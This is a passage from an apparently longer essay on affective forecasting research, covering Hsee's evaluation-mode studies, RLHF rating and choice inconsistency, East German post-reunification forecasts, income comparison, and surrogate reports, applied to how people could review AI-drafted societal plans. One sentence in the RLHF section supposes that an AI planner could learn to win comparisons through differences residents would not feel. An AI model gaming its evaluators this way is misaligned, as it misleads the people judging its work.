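Judging each option alone also has a drawback, because some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. In an experiment that Hsee published in 1996, people said how much they would pay two candidates for a programming job. One had more experience with a special computer language, and the other had better grades. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, while those who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades.

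Hsee argues that students know what a good grade is but not how much experience with an obscure programming language counts as a lot, so they relied on grades when they judged a candidate alone. When they saw both candidates, they could easily tell who had more experience and gave it more weight. An employer who needs a good programmer could reasonably prefer the judgment made by comparing the two.

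Hsee and Zhang confirmed that familiarity matters by repeating the poem study with a professor's grade for the book instead of its sales. Students gave nearly identical answers whether they saw one grade or all four. If reviewers understood every feature of a plan as well as students understand grades, the order in which they read the plans would hardly matter, but the features of an untried society are likely to be less familiar, like the obscure programming language.

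Suppose one plan would lead to 30 preventable deaths a year per million people and another to 60. Few reviewers could say whether 30 is high or low, so someone who read either plan alone might pass over the number and judge the plan by its working week instead. A reviewer who compared the two plans would see that the second would lead to twice as many deaths. This difference is worth considering even though most inhabitants would not feel it from day to day.

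Hsee and Zhang accept this kind of exception. They think people should compare options directly when the aim is something other than pleasant experience, as when an admissions officer looks for the most able students, or when people will go on comparing afterwards, as guests at a party compare dresses. When people will experience an option without comparing it to others, they recommend judging each option alone. A buyer of loudspeakers, for example, would listen to one set, write down an overall impression, go for a cup of tea and then listen to the other set in a different room. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

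### Single ratings and paired choices in AI training

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. Annotators either score each answer by itself or pick the better of two. These methods roughly correspond to separate and joint evaluation.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both individual ratings and paired choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. If one answer had scored 5 out of 7 and the other 4, they counted the first as preferred, then checked whether people also chose it when they saw the pair. The two methods gave different results in 58 percent of 500 comparisons by humans and 59.4 percent of comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

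These rates are very high, since someone who picked at random among the three possible verdicts (first, second or equal) would disagree two thirds of the time. But most of the disagreements may not be reversals. People gave many answers the top score, so many pairs tied on ratings, and a tie counted as a disagreement if people then chose either answer. The answers in inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality. People disagreed with each other even when they used the same method. A fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only about 63 percent of the time.

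Bansal and colleagues trace the problem to differences in how annotators assess an answer's qualities. In one comparison, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they had to pick. Seeing both answers seems to have drawn their attention to something that matters, as it did for the employers.

The evaluation method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used ratings to build one system for selecting answers and choices to build another. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-based system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based system led it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. An AI planner trained on paired choices might likewise become good at producing plans that win comparisons, including through differences that residents would not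 notice.

Judgments based on many comparisons agree better than judgments of single pairs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs (2025)* reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores for a set of texts and scores calculated from people's paired choices. A method can get many close pairs "wrong" and still put a long list in nearly the right order.

A study of Chinese paintings allows a cleaner comparison because the same experts both chose between pairs of works and scored works from 1 to 5. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts, five for each of three types of painting, judge 150 works on qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the experts was 0.795 for paired choices and 0.697 for scores. The experts agreed more when choosing in 14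 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

But choosing the better of two paintings doesn't show whether it is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the choices and fixed the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, two ways of turning choices into scores gave noticeably different results. A reviewer who only ranks plans has the same problem, because she could rank two unacceptable plans correctly. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are accurate, since experts who all exaggerate the same visible difference will agree with each other, and there is no later experience of a painting's quality to check them against.

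Other recent work gives reasons to distrust both methods. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* reports that most annotators in a dataset of harm ratings were more consistent than chance. But inconsistency varied gradually among them, so there was no separate group of unreliable annotators to exclude. *Aligning to Illusions (2026)* reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. So even when people clearly choose one plan over another, their preference may be less settled than it appears.

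### Two plans and five square meters

Suppose that two plans are alike except in two respects. Plan A gives each household 90 square meters and puts most jobs within a short walk. Plan B gives each household 95 square meters, but most people travel to work for an hour on a crowded train. A reviewer compares the plans and predicts how much happier people would be under B, on a scale from 0 to 100. (The numbers are invented.)

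| Difference under plan B | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five more square meters | +6 | +0.5 |
| A crowded train instead of a walk | −4 | −4 |
| Total | +2 | −3.5 |

The reviewer is right about the train and overestimates only how much the extra space will matter, but that mistake is enough to make her choose the worse plan. If the plans had differed only in floor space, she would have made the same mistake and still chosen correctly. Distinction bias does harm when people give a visible difference of degree more weight than something they would feel.

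Before anyone compares the two plans, separate groups of reviewers could each read one and predict an ordinary day under it. They would probably give the five square meters about the right weight. A direct comparison could then cover deaths, legal rights and other matters that are hard to judge in isolation, or that count whether or not people feel them.

Hsee and Zhang note that a buyer who sees only one house still compares it with her present home. A reviewer who reads only one plan likewise compares it with where she lives. If her home has 100 square meters, both plans fall below her reference point, and she feels a loss where someone else would see a difference of degree. People who grow up in 90 square meters would have a different reference point, so they may never feel that loss.

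## East Germany after reunification: change that reaches everyone

In most of the studies so far, one person's life changed while the lives of the people around them did not. A dialysis patient has healthy neighbors, and a rejected job applicant knows people with jobs. An AI plan for a whole society would change the neighbors' lives too. East Germany after 1990 is a rare case in which a whole society changed while a survey was recording what people expected.

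The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Within a year, East Germany had joined West Germany and adopted its currency, laws and market economy. The German Socio-Economic Panel, the annual survey behind much of the research on disability and unemployment, then began asking East Germans how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and, right after that, how satisfied they thought they would be in five years.

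Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2003), in *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?*, compared these forecasts from 2,725 East Germans aged 21 to 64 with what the same people reported five years later. The table shows the averages, with West Germans for comparison.

| Forecast made in, for | East: forecast | East: report | East: error | West: forecast | West: report | West: error |
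|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, for 1996 | 7.31 | 6.38 | +0.93 | 7.36 | 7.07 | +0.29 |
| 1992, for 1997 | 6.97 | 6.33 | +0.64 | 7.21 | 6.94 | +0.27 |
| 1993, for 1998 | 6.74 | 6.41 | +0.33 | 7.01 | 6.94 | +0.07 |
| 1994, for 1999 | 6.58 | 6.55 | +0.03 | 7.17 | 7.09 | +0.08 |

(The paper prints the last two West German errors with a minus sign, but its own averages give a plus.)

In 1991, East Germans expected to be about as satisfied by 1996 as West Germans already were. They were right that things would get better, but they overestimated their 1996 satisfaction by almost a full point. Their satisfaction rose during the 1990s and came closer to the West German level without reaching it. Although a popular slogan of the time asked Chancellor Helmut Kohl to lead them by the hand into the "economic wonderland", 27 percent expected in 1991 to be no more satisfied in five years than they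 already were.

Neither question mentioned reunification, so this error can't come from the mismatch that Levine and colleagues found in other studies, where only the forecasting question named the event. *How well do individuals predict their future life satisfaction?* (2009), the published version, also reports that most East Germans overestimated their future life satisfaction at first and that the average forecast was correct by 1994.

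The error disappeared mainly because people lowered their expectations. Between 1991 and 1994, the average forecast fell by 0.73 points, while the satisfaction people later reported rose by only 0.17.

### A mistake that most people shared

Some East Germans misjudged their future satisfaction by more than others. In 1991, the error was 0.08 points smaller for each additional year of schooling and 0.29 points larger among people living along the old border. Those who moved to West Germany overestimated their satisfaction by 1.35 points more than those who stayed. Former Communist Party members made errors about as large as everyone else's.

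Older people also made smaller errors, but this may have had little to do with reunification. The difference between old and young was larger in 1994, when the average error had almost disappeared, than in 1991. Other research using the same survey found that young Germans generally expect too much of the future and old ones too little.

All these characteristics together explained very little. Frijters and colleagues show this by splitting up the average squared error:

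average squared error = (average error)² + variance of forecasts + variance of reports − 2 × covariance of the two

For the 1991 forecasts, that is 0.99 + 2.89 + 3.19 − 1.82 = 5.25. The first term, the mistake people had in common, made up about a fifth of the total. Age, schooling, income and the other characteristics accounted for about 2 percent.

For the 1994 forecasts, the sum is 0.02 + 2.96 + 3.58 − 2.44 = 4.12. The shared mistake had almost vanished, but a typical forecast was still off by about 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 in 1991. Relative accuracy improved a little, with the implied correlation between forecasts and reports rising from 0.30 to 0.37.

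The shared part of the error matters most in a vote. If one voter's forecast is two points too high and another's is two points too low, their errors may cancel out in the count, but an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction will remain however many people vote.

It is harder to say why East Germans made this forecasting error. They may have misjudged how life in a richer and freer country would feel, or they may have judged that correctly but expected a stronger economy than they got. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish shared misjudgment from shared bad luck with their data, because there was only one reunification.

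Luck may also have made the later forecasts more accurate. East Germany was in a recession in 1994 and a boom in 1999. People who were unemployed in 1994 underestimated their future satisfaction by about half a point relative to people who had jobs, presumably because they did not foresee the boom. Frijters and colleagues interpret the shrinking error as learning, but people who had simply stopped expecting change would also be right on average once satisfaction had stopped changing much.

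In some ways, East Germans had an easier task than a reviewer of an AI plan. They were already living in the new country when they made the first of these forecasts, and they could see roughly where they were heading by looking at West Germany. People voting on an AI plan would have no such example to look at. East Germans' over-optimism does not show that they were wrong to want reunification, because that depends on how satisfied they would have been without it, which no survey could measure.

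### The same question after personal events

The survey also shows how people predict their satisfaction after events that affect them individually. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) used the survey's data from 1991 to 2004 to compare the forecasts people made in the first interview after an event with their satisfaction about five years later. They measured both against each person's own satisfaction more than three years before the event, so that people who are always cheerful or gloomy would not distort the result. They also adjusted for age to account for the general optimism of the young.

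| Event | Satisfaction at first interview | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
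| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

People were too pessimistic after a spouse's death, a job loss or the onset of a disability, and slightly too optimistic after getting married. The errors for disability and marriage are marginally significant, and those for separation and divorce could easily be due to chance.

The row on plant closures deals with a possible objection. People who turn gloomy may lose their jobs because of it, and their gloom would then explain the low forecasts. A factory that shuts down dismisses cheerful workers too, and these workers were even further off than the unemployed in general. (There were 358 of them, and 210 were still in the survey five years later.)

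A widow may underestimate her future satisfaction because she doesn't foresee adapting or because she doesn't foresee finding a new partner. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at people who were still widowed after five years. These people had underestimated their satisfaction by 0.63 points, just like the whole group, so new partners can't explain the error. People who remained disabled had also been too pessimistic. People who remained unemployed had, if anything, been too optimistic, though there were few of them.

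The order of the questions is another possible cause. People always rated their present satisfaction first, and may have adjusted that rating slightly to make their forecast. Odermatt and Stutzer reply that such adjustments should have produced an error after every event that changed satisfaction. But newly separated people, who were 0.60 points below their usual level, correctly predicted a full recovery.

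Except after separation and divorce, these forecasts fit the formula for projection bias, which puts a forecast somewhere between the present feeling and the future one. Odermatt and Stutzer calculated α, the weight on the present, at between 0.33 and 0.56, close to the values for hunger and coffee mugs. (Here, α also includes mistakes about what would happen, such as finding a job.)

The East German forecasts of 1991 do not fit the formula. East Germans were much less satisfied in 1991 than they expected to be later, so giving too much weight to the present would have made their forecasts too low. But the average forecast was higher than their actual satisfaction in either 1991 or 1996, so something else must have raised it. They may have expected too much of the economy, or thought about what they would gain without considering that everyone around them would gain it too.

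### When everyone gets richer

Relative standing is a person's position compared with others, for example in income. If people care about it, a worker who gets a raise benefits both from being able to buy more and from moving up compared with her colleagues. When the whole country gets a raise, she benefits only from being able to buy more.

Suppose that well-being followed this formula:

well-being = ln(own income) + 2 × ln(own income / average income)

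The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of income worth the same amount, whether from 20,000 to 40,000 or from 40,000 to 80,000. The second part is zero for someone with an average income. The formula and the weight of 2 are only an illustration. The table shows what a person with an average income gains.

| Change | From own income | From relative standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her income doubles | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
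| Everyone's income doubles | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A forecaster who imagines their income doubling, but forgets that everyone else's will double too, predicts a gain of 2.08, three times the real gain of 0.69. If everyone's income halved instead, the same forecaster would expect a loss three times the real one.

This mistake is easy to make because people mostly know how a raise feels from times when others didn't get one. A reviewer who reads that a plan will double incomes may remember how her last promotion felt and expect the plan to make people feel even better.

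Reunification could also have affected East Germans' relative standing by changing whom they compared themselves with. An East German engineer in 1985 probably compared her apartment and car with her neighbors'. By 1995, she may have been comparing them with those of engineers in Hamburg. She could then own more than ever and still feel that she had fallen behind. If so, those who moved west should have been especially disappointed, and they were. But their disappointment could also have come from having more trouble finding work or friends than they expected.

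The German forecasts can't show whether relative standing was the cause, because the interviewers did not ask people whom they compared themselves with or what they expected others to earn. Ferrer-i-Carbonell studied the same panel and found that people were less satisfied when others of similar age and education in their part of Germany earned more. Luttmer (2004) calls this research "compelling" in *Neighbors as Negatives*. So relative standing probably matters to Germans. To show that they overlooked it in their forecasts, researchers would have to ask people to predict both their own incomes and everyone else's.

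The East German data from 1991 to 1999 also provide some evidence against a related theory by the economist Richard Easterlin. He argued that people nearly always expect to be happier in the future because they foresee a higher income but do not foresee that they will also want more. Only 44 percent of the East Germans' forecasts were higher than their satisfaction at the time.

### Neighbors, tax records and unemployment

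Luttmer tested whether Americans are less happy when their neighbors earn more. The data came from a national survey in which the same people rated their happiness from 1 to 7 in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. "Neighbors" is used loosely here, because each area had about 150,000 inhabitants.

A local event such as a factory opening might affect both earnings and happiness, so simply comparing the two could mislead. Luttmer therefore estimated local earnings from each area's mix of jobs and what those jobs paid in other states. Among married and cohabiting people with similar incomes, those whose neighbors earned 10 percent more were about 0.02 points less happy. This difference is small, but an extra 10 percent of household income raised happiness by only about 0.01 points.

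The effect of a person's own income was probably larger than that, because people report their incomes inaccurately and Luttmer had also adjusted for home values. After correcting for this, Luttmer estimated that 10 percent more household income raised happiness by 0.035 points, while 10 percent more for the neighbors lowered it by 0.027. If everyone got 10 percent more, the gain would be only 0.008 points. Someone who thought only of her own raise would expect about four times the real gain, not far from the three times in the invented example. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so a raise for everyone might also have added nothing.

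People with rich neighbors may be unhappy for reasons other than comparison, such as high prices. Luttmer repeated the analysis without any measure of income that depends on local pay or prices. The effect shrank but remained significant. It was also more than twice as large among people who saw a neighbor socially at least once a month as among those who did so less often, which comparison explains better than high prices do. Seeing friends from outside the neighborhood made no such difference.

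People with richer neighbors also worried more often about paying their bills and argued more often with their partners about money. If they were just as happy as other people and only had a stricter idea of what "happy" means, these more concrete questions should have shown no difference. But their health was no worse, and their scores on a depression scale were hardly any higher.

Most of this evidence compares people in different places, which is its main weakness. When Luttmer compared the same people at two times, the effect was about as large but only marginally significant. Among those who had not moved, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

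Luttmer did not ask anyone for a forecast, but quotes a prediction by Loewenstein and colleagues. Someone may buy a small house in a wealthy neighborhood partly because the address impresses people in her old apartment building, without foreseeing that she will soon compare her house with the bigger ones next door. The movers from East Germany may have made a similar mistake.

Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to look up online, and people learned more about each other's incomes. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to test the effect of this change. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

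This is stronger evidence that comparing incomes affects happiness than differences between neighborhoods are, because the websites showed people others' incomes without giving them any money. Still, a poorer Norwegian who looked up her colleagues may have been upset to learn that her employer was underpaying her, and not only that she ranked below them. A wider happiness gap between rich and poor also doesn't show whether Norwegians became less happy on average, since the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

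Losses may hurt less when others share them. Andrew Clark tested this for joblessness in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using seven years of data from a British panel. Unemployed people reported higher well-being when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or someone else in their household was. The pattern was much stronger for men. This may be partly because unemployed people feel less envy of others' wages and less shame where joblessness is common.

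A reviewer who judges a plan for a society without jobs by how unemployed people feel today would therefore probably be too pessimistic. The size of this error is unclear, because even in the worst-hit British regions most adults who wanted work had it.

### Whether economic growth makes a country happier

If happiness depended only on relative standing, economic growth could not make a country happier, because it can't raise everyone's rank. Easterlin raised this possibility in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). Within a country, richer people said they were happier than poorer people, but average happiness did not seem to rise as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

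Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed it in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data on many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied. The difference between rich and poor countries was about as large as one would expect from the difference between rich and poor people within a country. In the formula above, this would give relative standing a weight close to zero. They also found that happiness tended to rise as countries grew richer. Japan had looked like an exception, but the wording of its survey question had changed over the years. The United States remained an exception, since Americans had become much richer but no happier.

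Easterlin and colleagues replied in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010) that their critics had confused the short run with the long run. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so happiness and income move together over a few years. But Easterlin and colleagues found that, over ten years or more, happiness had not risen more in countries with faster growth. On this view, the rise in East German satisfaction during the 1990s could be a recovery from the collapse of the old economy rather than a lasting effect of higher incomes.

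China is the most striking example on Easterlin's side. In *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), he and his colleagues found that satisfaction fell and then partly recovered, while average consumption quadrupled. But the Chinese also lost secure jobs and the benefits that came with them, so the result does not isolate the effect of income. Whichever cause mattered more, someone in 1990 who predicted satisfaction only from how much richer the country would become would have been badly wrong.

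Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor restated the case in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), again naming social comparison as the main reason growth fails to raise happiness. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik proposed a different explanation in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They think people reinterpret the rating scale as their country changes, so that a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in 1950. They used old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present and past lives. After correcting for this reinterpretation, they concluded that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

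The correction depends on people's memories of how they used to feel, and the diabetic transplant patients remembered their earlier lives as worse than they had rated them at the time. If people generally misremember in this way, some of the progress Prati and Senik found may not be real.

Part of the East German error could also come from a change in how people used the scale. Someone who predicted a 7 in 1991 may have been thinking of the best lives she had seen in East Germany. By 1996, she knew how people lived in the West, and she may have given only a 6 to the same life she had predicted. Odermatt and Stutzer tested for such shifts by checking whether people rated the previous year differently in hindsight, and found no sign of them after widowhood or unemployment. But a widow still lives among the same people and has much the same idea of a good life, whereas East Germans could now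 compare their lives with those in the West.

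## Speed dates and adaptation exercises: attempts to correct forecasts

Most East Germans made the same error in 1991, so collecting more forecasts would not have corrected it. Researchers have tried two ways of correcting such errors. One is an exercise that helps people imagine a situation more realistically. The other is a surrogate report, in which someone who has already had an experience describes how it felt. People can use this report instead of their imagination.

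### One woman's rating of a speed date

Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, sent female students on five-minute speed dates with male students. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, hometown and favorite book. Others saw only one earlier woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then saw the information she had missed, so all the women had both kinds of information when their dates began (National Geographic, *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*).

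Women who forecast from the rating made errors 49 percent smaller than those who used the profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). Yet 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84 percent thought the same about a date with a different man.

The experiment was small, with 33 women and eight men, and only 25 of the women made forecasts. The other eight were presumably each the first to meet one of the men, so they had no earlier rating to use.

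The rating may also have changed how the dates felt. In *Extreme updating*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed to a 1993 study in which women's opinions of a man moved towards another woman's opinion of him. All the women in the speed-date experiment knew the earlier rating before they met the man. If it swayed them, their enjoyment would have been closer to it, which would have inflated the accuracy of forecasts based on it.

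It is also unclear what the women learned from the rating. They enjoyed the dates more than they had predicted, so they may have learned mainly that a short date with a stranger is fairly pleasant. That would bring their predictions closer to how much they enjoyed the dates, but it would not help them choose between two men.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that another student would supposedly use to assign them one of three personality types. Everyone received the least flattering type. Some had predicted their reaction after reading descriptions of all three types, and others after seeing only how one earlier student had felt about receiving that same type. The second group's errors were 63 percent smaller. Because every student received the same type, this experiment too tested how well students predicted the level of a feeling, not how well they ranked outcomes.

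### Why a stranger's report can beat imagination

Someone who has been through an experience reports on all of it, including the parts a forecaster would leave out. The student with the unflattering verdict had already had time to find fault with it. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson that shows the same advantage. People received a prize, did a tedious task and reported how they felt. Other people then predicted how they would feel. Some knew what the prize was, and others knew only how one earlier participant had felt. Only the second group predicted their feelings accurately, apparently because the first group pictured the prize and forgot about the boredom.

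A surrogate is useful only if she reacts much as the forecaster would. Gilbert thinks most people react similarly. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two random people each ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent. He has not tested this, and much of the agreement would come from easy comparisons, such as a warm bed against a broken leg. Two plans that both reach a vote will probably be harder to rank. Gilbert accepts that surrogates are a poor guide where reactions vary widely.

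A simple formula shows how much such variation matters. Suppose that people's reactions to an experience have a standard deviation of σ, and that the forecaster and *n* surrogates are random members of the same population. If she uses the surrogates' average as her forecast, then

typical error for her own feeling = σ × √(1 + 1/n)

typical error for the population's average feeling = σ / √n

("Typical error" here is the square root of the average squared error.) The table uses an invented σ of 15 on a 100-point scale.

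| Surrogates | Error for her own feeling | Error for the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.5 |

A woman choosing a date gains little from more than about ten reports, because the remaining error comes from how she differs from other people. A reviewer estimating how a population feels on average can keep gaining from more reports, but only if the surrogates resemble that population. Reports from a thousand volunteers who all love the countryside would give a precise average for people who love the countryside, but could misrepresent the wider population.

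### Patients' ratings next to a description of the disease

In the speed-date experiment, the women had to forecast from one kind of information at a time, but outside a laboratory people usually have both kinds. Walsh and Ayton therefore asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some learned that ten people with the condition had an average happiness of 6.5, a real figure for kidney disease.

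Those who read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis predicted 3.83. Those who saw only the patients' average, without learning the disease, predicted 5.69. Those who saw both predicted 4.36. Adding the patients' average to the description therefore raised forecasts by only about half a point, leaving them more than two points below what the patients reported.

People may have distrusted the number because of what they already believed about dialysis. To rule this out, Walsh and Ayton invented a disease, "piciloma", which causes occasional headaches and shivers, and varied the happiness that patients supposedly reported.

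| Patients' supposed happiness | Forecast from the number alone | Forecast from number and description |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| 7 | 5.85 | 5.42 |

When the patients' supposed happiness rose by four points, forecasts rose by 1.9 points without a description and by 0.8 with one. People therefore gave the number roughly half its full weight, and about a fifth when a description also gave them something to imagine.

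The students discounted the patients' average just as much when it supposedly came from 1,000 patients instead of ten. In an experiment on kidney disease, they treated it the same way when predicting the happiness of someone close to them. Some caution is reasonable, since a healthy student of 21 may well differ from the average patient. None of the students fell ill during these experiments, so the patients' average is only an estimate of how they would have felt.

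In one experiment, Walsh and Ayton made up an average happiness score of 2.5 for kidney patients and gave it to some people as real. Their forecasts were about 3.3, lower than those of people who had seen no number. Surrogate reports can mislead reviewers as easily as they can help them, so it matters who collects the reports and whether anyone can check them.

### Two exercises for judging disability

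If people keep relying on imagination even when they have a better guide, improving what they imagine would help. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tested whether two kinds of exercise changed healthy people's views of disability. One broadened their attention to the rest of life, to counter the focusing illusion. The other drew their attention to adaptation, including how they had got over bad events in the past.

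Walsh and Ayton report that the first kind had little effect, as three other studies had found, but the second made forecasts less gloomy. *Decision-making strategies*, a review of research on health care decisions, also reports that thinking about adaptation narrowed the gap between healthy people's estimates and patients' own ratings. Ubel and colleagues concluded that people misjudge disability mainly because they don't foresee adapting to it.

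The first exercise failed, although Wilson and Gilbert (2005) cite the success of a similar one with football fans. The results may differ because a lost game leaves the rest of the week unchanged, while someone who lists the activities of an ordinary day and then imagines doing them in a wheelchair may think of difficulties instead of distractions. If so, the exercise would also do little for a reviewer assessing a plan that would change most of the day.

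An adaptation exercise would make forecasts milder even where a loss lasts, as unemployment can. People can also expect too much adaptation. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve more than it did.

In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2013), 44 patients with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life by marking a line from 0 to 1. Shortly before leaving a rehabilitation center, they predicted an average rating of 0.75 for a date at least three months after discharge, but when that date came they reported an average of 0.65. By contrast, the newly disabled Germans in Odermatt and Stutzer's study were slightly too pessimistic about the next five years. Patients may expect to adapt sooner than they do and still underestimate how much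 they will eventually adapt.

The researchers who ran the speed-date experiment call attempts to improve people's imagination "disappointing" in a grant summary on Grantome, because some failed and others worked only in limited circumstances. They were seeking money to study surrogate reports, so they had a reason to stress these shortcomings. But their description fits the results on disability and football.

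### Forgetting the forecast

Even after years of disappointments and pleasant surprises, people still mispredict how they will feel. According to Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, one reason they don't learn from these errors is that they misremember their forecasts as closer to what they later felt. The table shows three of the paper's studies.

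| What people predicted | Forecast | Report | Forecast as they recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 football fans: happiness five days after a Super Bowl loss (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| 73 McCain supporters: happiness about Obama's victory a week later (1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| 30 students: effect of one jellybean on enjoyment of the next | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

For the last row, students predicted how much they would enjoy a jellybean flavor they liked moderately, first if they ate it after their favorite and then if they ate it after their least favorite. The "effect" is the difference between the two ratings. A month later they ate the jellybeans, found that the order mattered much less than they had expected, and remembered predicting an effect about that small.

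The McCain supporters answered a question about the election both times, so the change of question that Levine and colleagues criticized can't explain their forecasting error. They also didn't misremember their forecasts just to seem consistent, because the half who recalled their forecasts before rating their current feelings made the same mistake as the others.

People seem to use their present mood to reconstruct what they once expected. After the 2008 Democratic primaries, Meyvis and colleagues asked 52 students how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the nomination. Those listening to cheerful Mozart recalled expecting 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to somber Mahler recalled expecting 5.54. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.05).

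To see whether misremembering prevents learning, the researchers asked 40 students about an important purchase they were considering. The students expected the purchase to make them much happier by the end of the semester, but those who made it were no happier than those who didn't. Students who remembered their forecasts fairly well then lowered their rating of how much a purchase affects happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. The others lowered it by 0.27, which could be due to chance. The link between remembering a forecast and revising the rating is only a correlation, and just 11 of the students had bought anything.

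The jellybean study tested the same idea with an experiment. After eating the jellybeans, some students saw their original forecasts again, and then all the students predicted the same kind of effect for ice cream. On average, students who had seen their forecasts predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller for ice cream than for jellybeans, while the rest predicted one 11.9 points smaller. Chance may explain part of this difference, because the averages imply that the reminded students' jellybean forecasts were already more extreme, at about 41 points against 30. But their ice cream forecasts were milder than the other students', at about 9 points against 18.

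People who remember their forecasts correctly can still fail to learn from their errors. Meyvis and colleagues cite cyclists who enjoyed a trip less than they had expected but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had expected. Misremembering the trip hid the error, just as misremembering the forecast would have. Other people remembered correctly that the order of jellybeans had hardly mattered, yet still expected order to matter for songs.

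The remedy takes little effort. If a plan takes effect in stages, reviewers could write down how they expect each stage to feel, then compare those forecasts with residents' reports before voting on the next stage. This would not help with the first vote or with a plan that takes effect all at once.

### Reports on parts of an untried world

Nobody can give a surrogate report on a society that has never existed, but reviewers could ask people who already live with one of its features, such as a three-day working week or a town without cars. The Happier Lives Institute gives an example of what outsiders miss. Donors expected homeless people to rate psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81 out of 10 and physical needs, such as food, at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

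The difficulty is that features can affect each other. Suppose that people in an ordinary town average 60 on a 100-point scale of well-being. (These numbers are invented.)

| Way of life | Average well-being |
|---|---|
| Ordinary town, five-day week | 60 |
| Ordinary town, three-day week | 66 |
| Town without cars, five-day week | 62 |
| Town without cars, three-day week: sum of the two gains | 68 |
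| Town without cars, three-day week: actual | 61 |

Each group of surrogates is right about its own life. But people with a three-day week may enjoy it largely because they can drive to see friends and family, which they couldn't do in a town without cars. A plan with ten new features has 45 pairs of features that could interact in this way, and most of those pairs may have no surrogates.

Some combinations matter less than people think. The jellybean eaters greatly overestimated how much one flavor would change the next, so a reviewer could also exaggerate how features will interact. But sweets eaten a few seconds apart are poor evidence about a whole way of life. In the prize experiment, someone who had received only the prize would have been a bad guide to what it was like to receive the prize and then do the tedious task.

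Surrogates also live among people who don't share the feature, so part of a man's enjoyment of a three-day week may come from having more free time than his neighbors. He probably also chose his hours, which people born into an AI-planned world would not have done. A trial town where everyone lives under the whole plan would show how more of the features combine, but its first residents would probably be volunteers who could leave.

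Even a surrogate who has lived with the same thing may not be enough. Gilbert told Time that the best person to predict a marriage might be someone who was once married to the same partner. He then objected that he was a different husband to his second wife than to his first, but laughed that people make this sort of excuse for ignoring surrogates. Both thoughts could be right. A society may also treat people differently, so one person's experience of it may not predict another's.

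Where no surrogates exist, reviewers might look at simulated outcomes, as evaluators of chatbot advice have done in experiments, or ask a language model how life under the plan would feel. Language models are trained on text in which huge numbers of people describe their experiences, so a model could work like a very large collection of surrogate reports. But that text also includes people's fears and forecasts. Healthy people may well have written more about how terrible dialysis must be than patients have written about an ordinary afternoon on it, and a model that repeats the common view would repeat its errors.

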